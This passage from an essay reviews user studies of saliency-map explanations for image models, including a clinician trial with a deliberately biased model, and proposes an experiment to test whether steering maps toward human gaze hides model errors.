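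The network's scores on fragments showing 5% of the picture are a poor guide to which map explains it best, because such small fragments gave it little information. It recognised no indoor scenes from them. The ranking changed with larger fragments. Above about 25% of the picture, the network did best with fragments chosen by XRAI, whose fragments of indoor scenes had been the hardest for people to recognise.

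Gaze recordings and drawings marked much the same areas of the photographs, and people recognised the resulting fragments equally well from either, but the network's performance differed greatly between the two. Saliency maps fitted to gaze and maps fitted to drawings might therefore please users equally but differ in faithfulness. The experiments did not test whether such maps are useful, because nobody had to judge the network and the full photograph would always have been easier to recognise than a fragment.

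### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect in at least one condition or measure. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies reported mixed results. They don't distinguish weak effects from strong ones, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

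How much saliency maps helped users depended more on the task than on the explanation method. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or fault in the model. In two studies with deliberately faulty models, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject it completely. Maps also helped people learn how a network tells two similar kinds of leaves apart, but did not help them learn why a network confuses two similar species of fox.

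Müller suspects that the maps failed on such confusions because they looked almost identical for right and wrong answers. Fitting maps to human attention could make such similar maps more common, because people look at the same parts of a fox whichever species the network predicts.

Saliency maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether the images were of everyday objects, similar birds or medical scans. But people who received maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar classes did better on a later test. The benefits in these image tasks came mostly from explanations of the model's correct answers, whereas in tasks about the model's behaviour, such as predicting its output, they came mostly from explanations of its wrong answers.

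The review also describes maps that made people agree more with the model without making people's judgments more accurate. When a map highlights informative areas, people tend to infer that the model's answer is right. In one study, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

Müller also points out that automated scores usually disagree with how well people perform. This is true of both faithfulness scores and scores for similarity to regions that people selected, the kind HAG-XAI improves most.

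### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a flawed model in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each was also due to see three cases with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased one, and half of the clinicians received heatmaps over the chest X-rays as well. These are the changes from their unaided accuracy, in percentage points:

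| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps gave a clue to the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. To recognize the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with age and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation conveys.

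This result weakens one objection to steering saliency maps towards gaze. If users overlook an odd map, making it look normal removes a warning that few of them would have used. But losing that warning could be serious for engineers who inspect maps to find faults, the use of saliency maps that Müller's review supports best.

Heatmaps also added little for the 35 neurosurgeons whose ratings Jin and colleagues reanalysed. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last gain was about seven of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. It could have come from a further look at the scan, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

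Doctors may also notice bad advice without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they chose drug doses for a simulated patient. A screen showed advice from an invented AI system and four explanations, none of which was a saliency map over an image. The doctors fixated on the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations) than when it was safe (704), but almost all of the extra fixations were on the advice itself.

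The doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The amount they looked at each explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The closest test of human-made maps on wrong outputs used text instead of images. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) first collected 156 explanations, some highlighted words and others written, from 40 people for answers to questions about a text. In the main experiment, 136 people worked with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong, and explanations from people, ChatGPT or two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

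Participants found the human saliency maps more helpful than the computed ones, and the two overlapped little. Performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Integrated Gradients had the lowest scores for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the participants who saw its maps performed best. Participants in two conditions without explanations also performed better on average than those who saw the human maps.

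Participants who reported more trust tended to perform worse. This is partly due to the study design, since half of the system's answers were wrong and anyone who accepted them all would be right only half the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same person would be right 90% of the time, and more trust might go with better performance.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people compare the highlights with their own idea of what is relevant. Suppose a text says that work on a bridge began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932, but the system gives 1923 as the opening year. A person asked to support that answer would probably highlight the sentence with both dates. This highlight looks sensible, which makes the wrong answer more convincing.

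An explanation can also be incorrect even when the model's answer is right, and a map steered towards gaze may be incorrect in this way. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) points out that few studies have examined the harm incorrect explanations can do when people and AI systems work together.

Other explanations give users something to check. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) had 501 people decide whether to pick mushrooms using an image classifier. Separate groups saw Grad-CAM maps, nearest-neighbour examples (known images that the network treats as most similar), or concepts that parts of the network respond to.

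Nearest-neighbour examples improved decisions the most, and Grad-CAM was less useful than Humer and colleagues had expected. All three explanation methods seemed to work best when they gave users a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. A user shown a similar mushroom can compare its cap and stem with those of the new one, whereas a heatmap over the cap shows only that the network used the cap.

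Experts don't always find training examples useful. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, intensive-care doctors rated them 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The doctors had to choose a dose, and similar past patients may be harder to compare than similar mushrooms.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared gaze-fitted and unadjusted saliency maps for the same image model, with both right and wrong outputs. To do so, researchers could ask people to accept or reject each output, and record how often they accept the right and the wrong ones. An invented example shows why they need both figures:

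| | Unadjusted maps | Steering makes outputs more convincing | Steering makes maps clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Correct decisions, model right 90% of the time | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| Correct decisions, model right 50% of the time | 70% | 65% | 74% |

A correct decision means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one. The measure d′ separates users' ability to tell right from wrong outputs from their general readiness to accept. It converts each acceptance rate to a position z on the normal curve and takes the difference:

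d′ = z(right outputs accepted) − z(wrong outputs accepted)

Qi and colleagues used the same measure for hits and misses. With a model that is right 90% of the time, both kinds of steering raise the share of correct decisions to 85%, but one of them makes users worse at spotting errors. Only d′ and the share of wrong outputs that users accept show this.

People may become more suspicious when half of the outputs they see are wrong, but a more realistic error rate would require more trials per person. Researchers would also have to use equally difficult images for right and wrong outputs, since users could otherwise reject outputs for blurred images without looking at the saliency maps. For an object detector, the errors would be false alarms and wrong labels, because a missed object has no map.

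Four separate groups of participants would be enough for the main comparison. One would see only the model's outputs. Each of the other three would also see one kind of saliency map: the unadjusted maps, the HAG-XAI maps, or equally smooth maps fitted to shuffled gaze.

Such a study is feasible. Each group would need about 385 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the acceptance of wrong outputs. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the study would need more than that. If everyone judges 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 56 people, or 224 across four groups. Detecting a difference between the effects on right and wrong outputs would take more people.

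Researchers could also test understanding by covering part of a new picture and asking participants to predict how the model would respond. Qi and colleagues covered only parts of the targets, which people would expect a detector to use. Covering shadows, road markings and neighbouring vehicles too would show whether users had learned about features they had not expected it to use.

One version of the detector should have a known fault, such as a planted reliance on the shadows under cars. If people who saw HAG-XAI maps noticed the fault as often as people who saw the unadjusted maps, there would be much less reason to fear that steering hides errors. If the HAG-XAI group noticed it less often but rated the detector as more trustworthy, the extra trust would be unwarranted.
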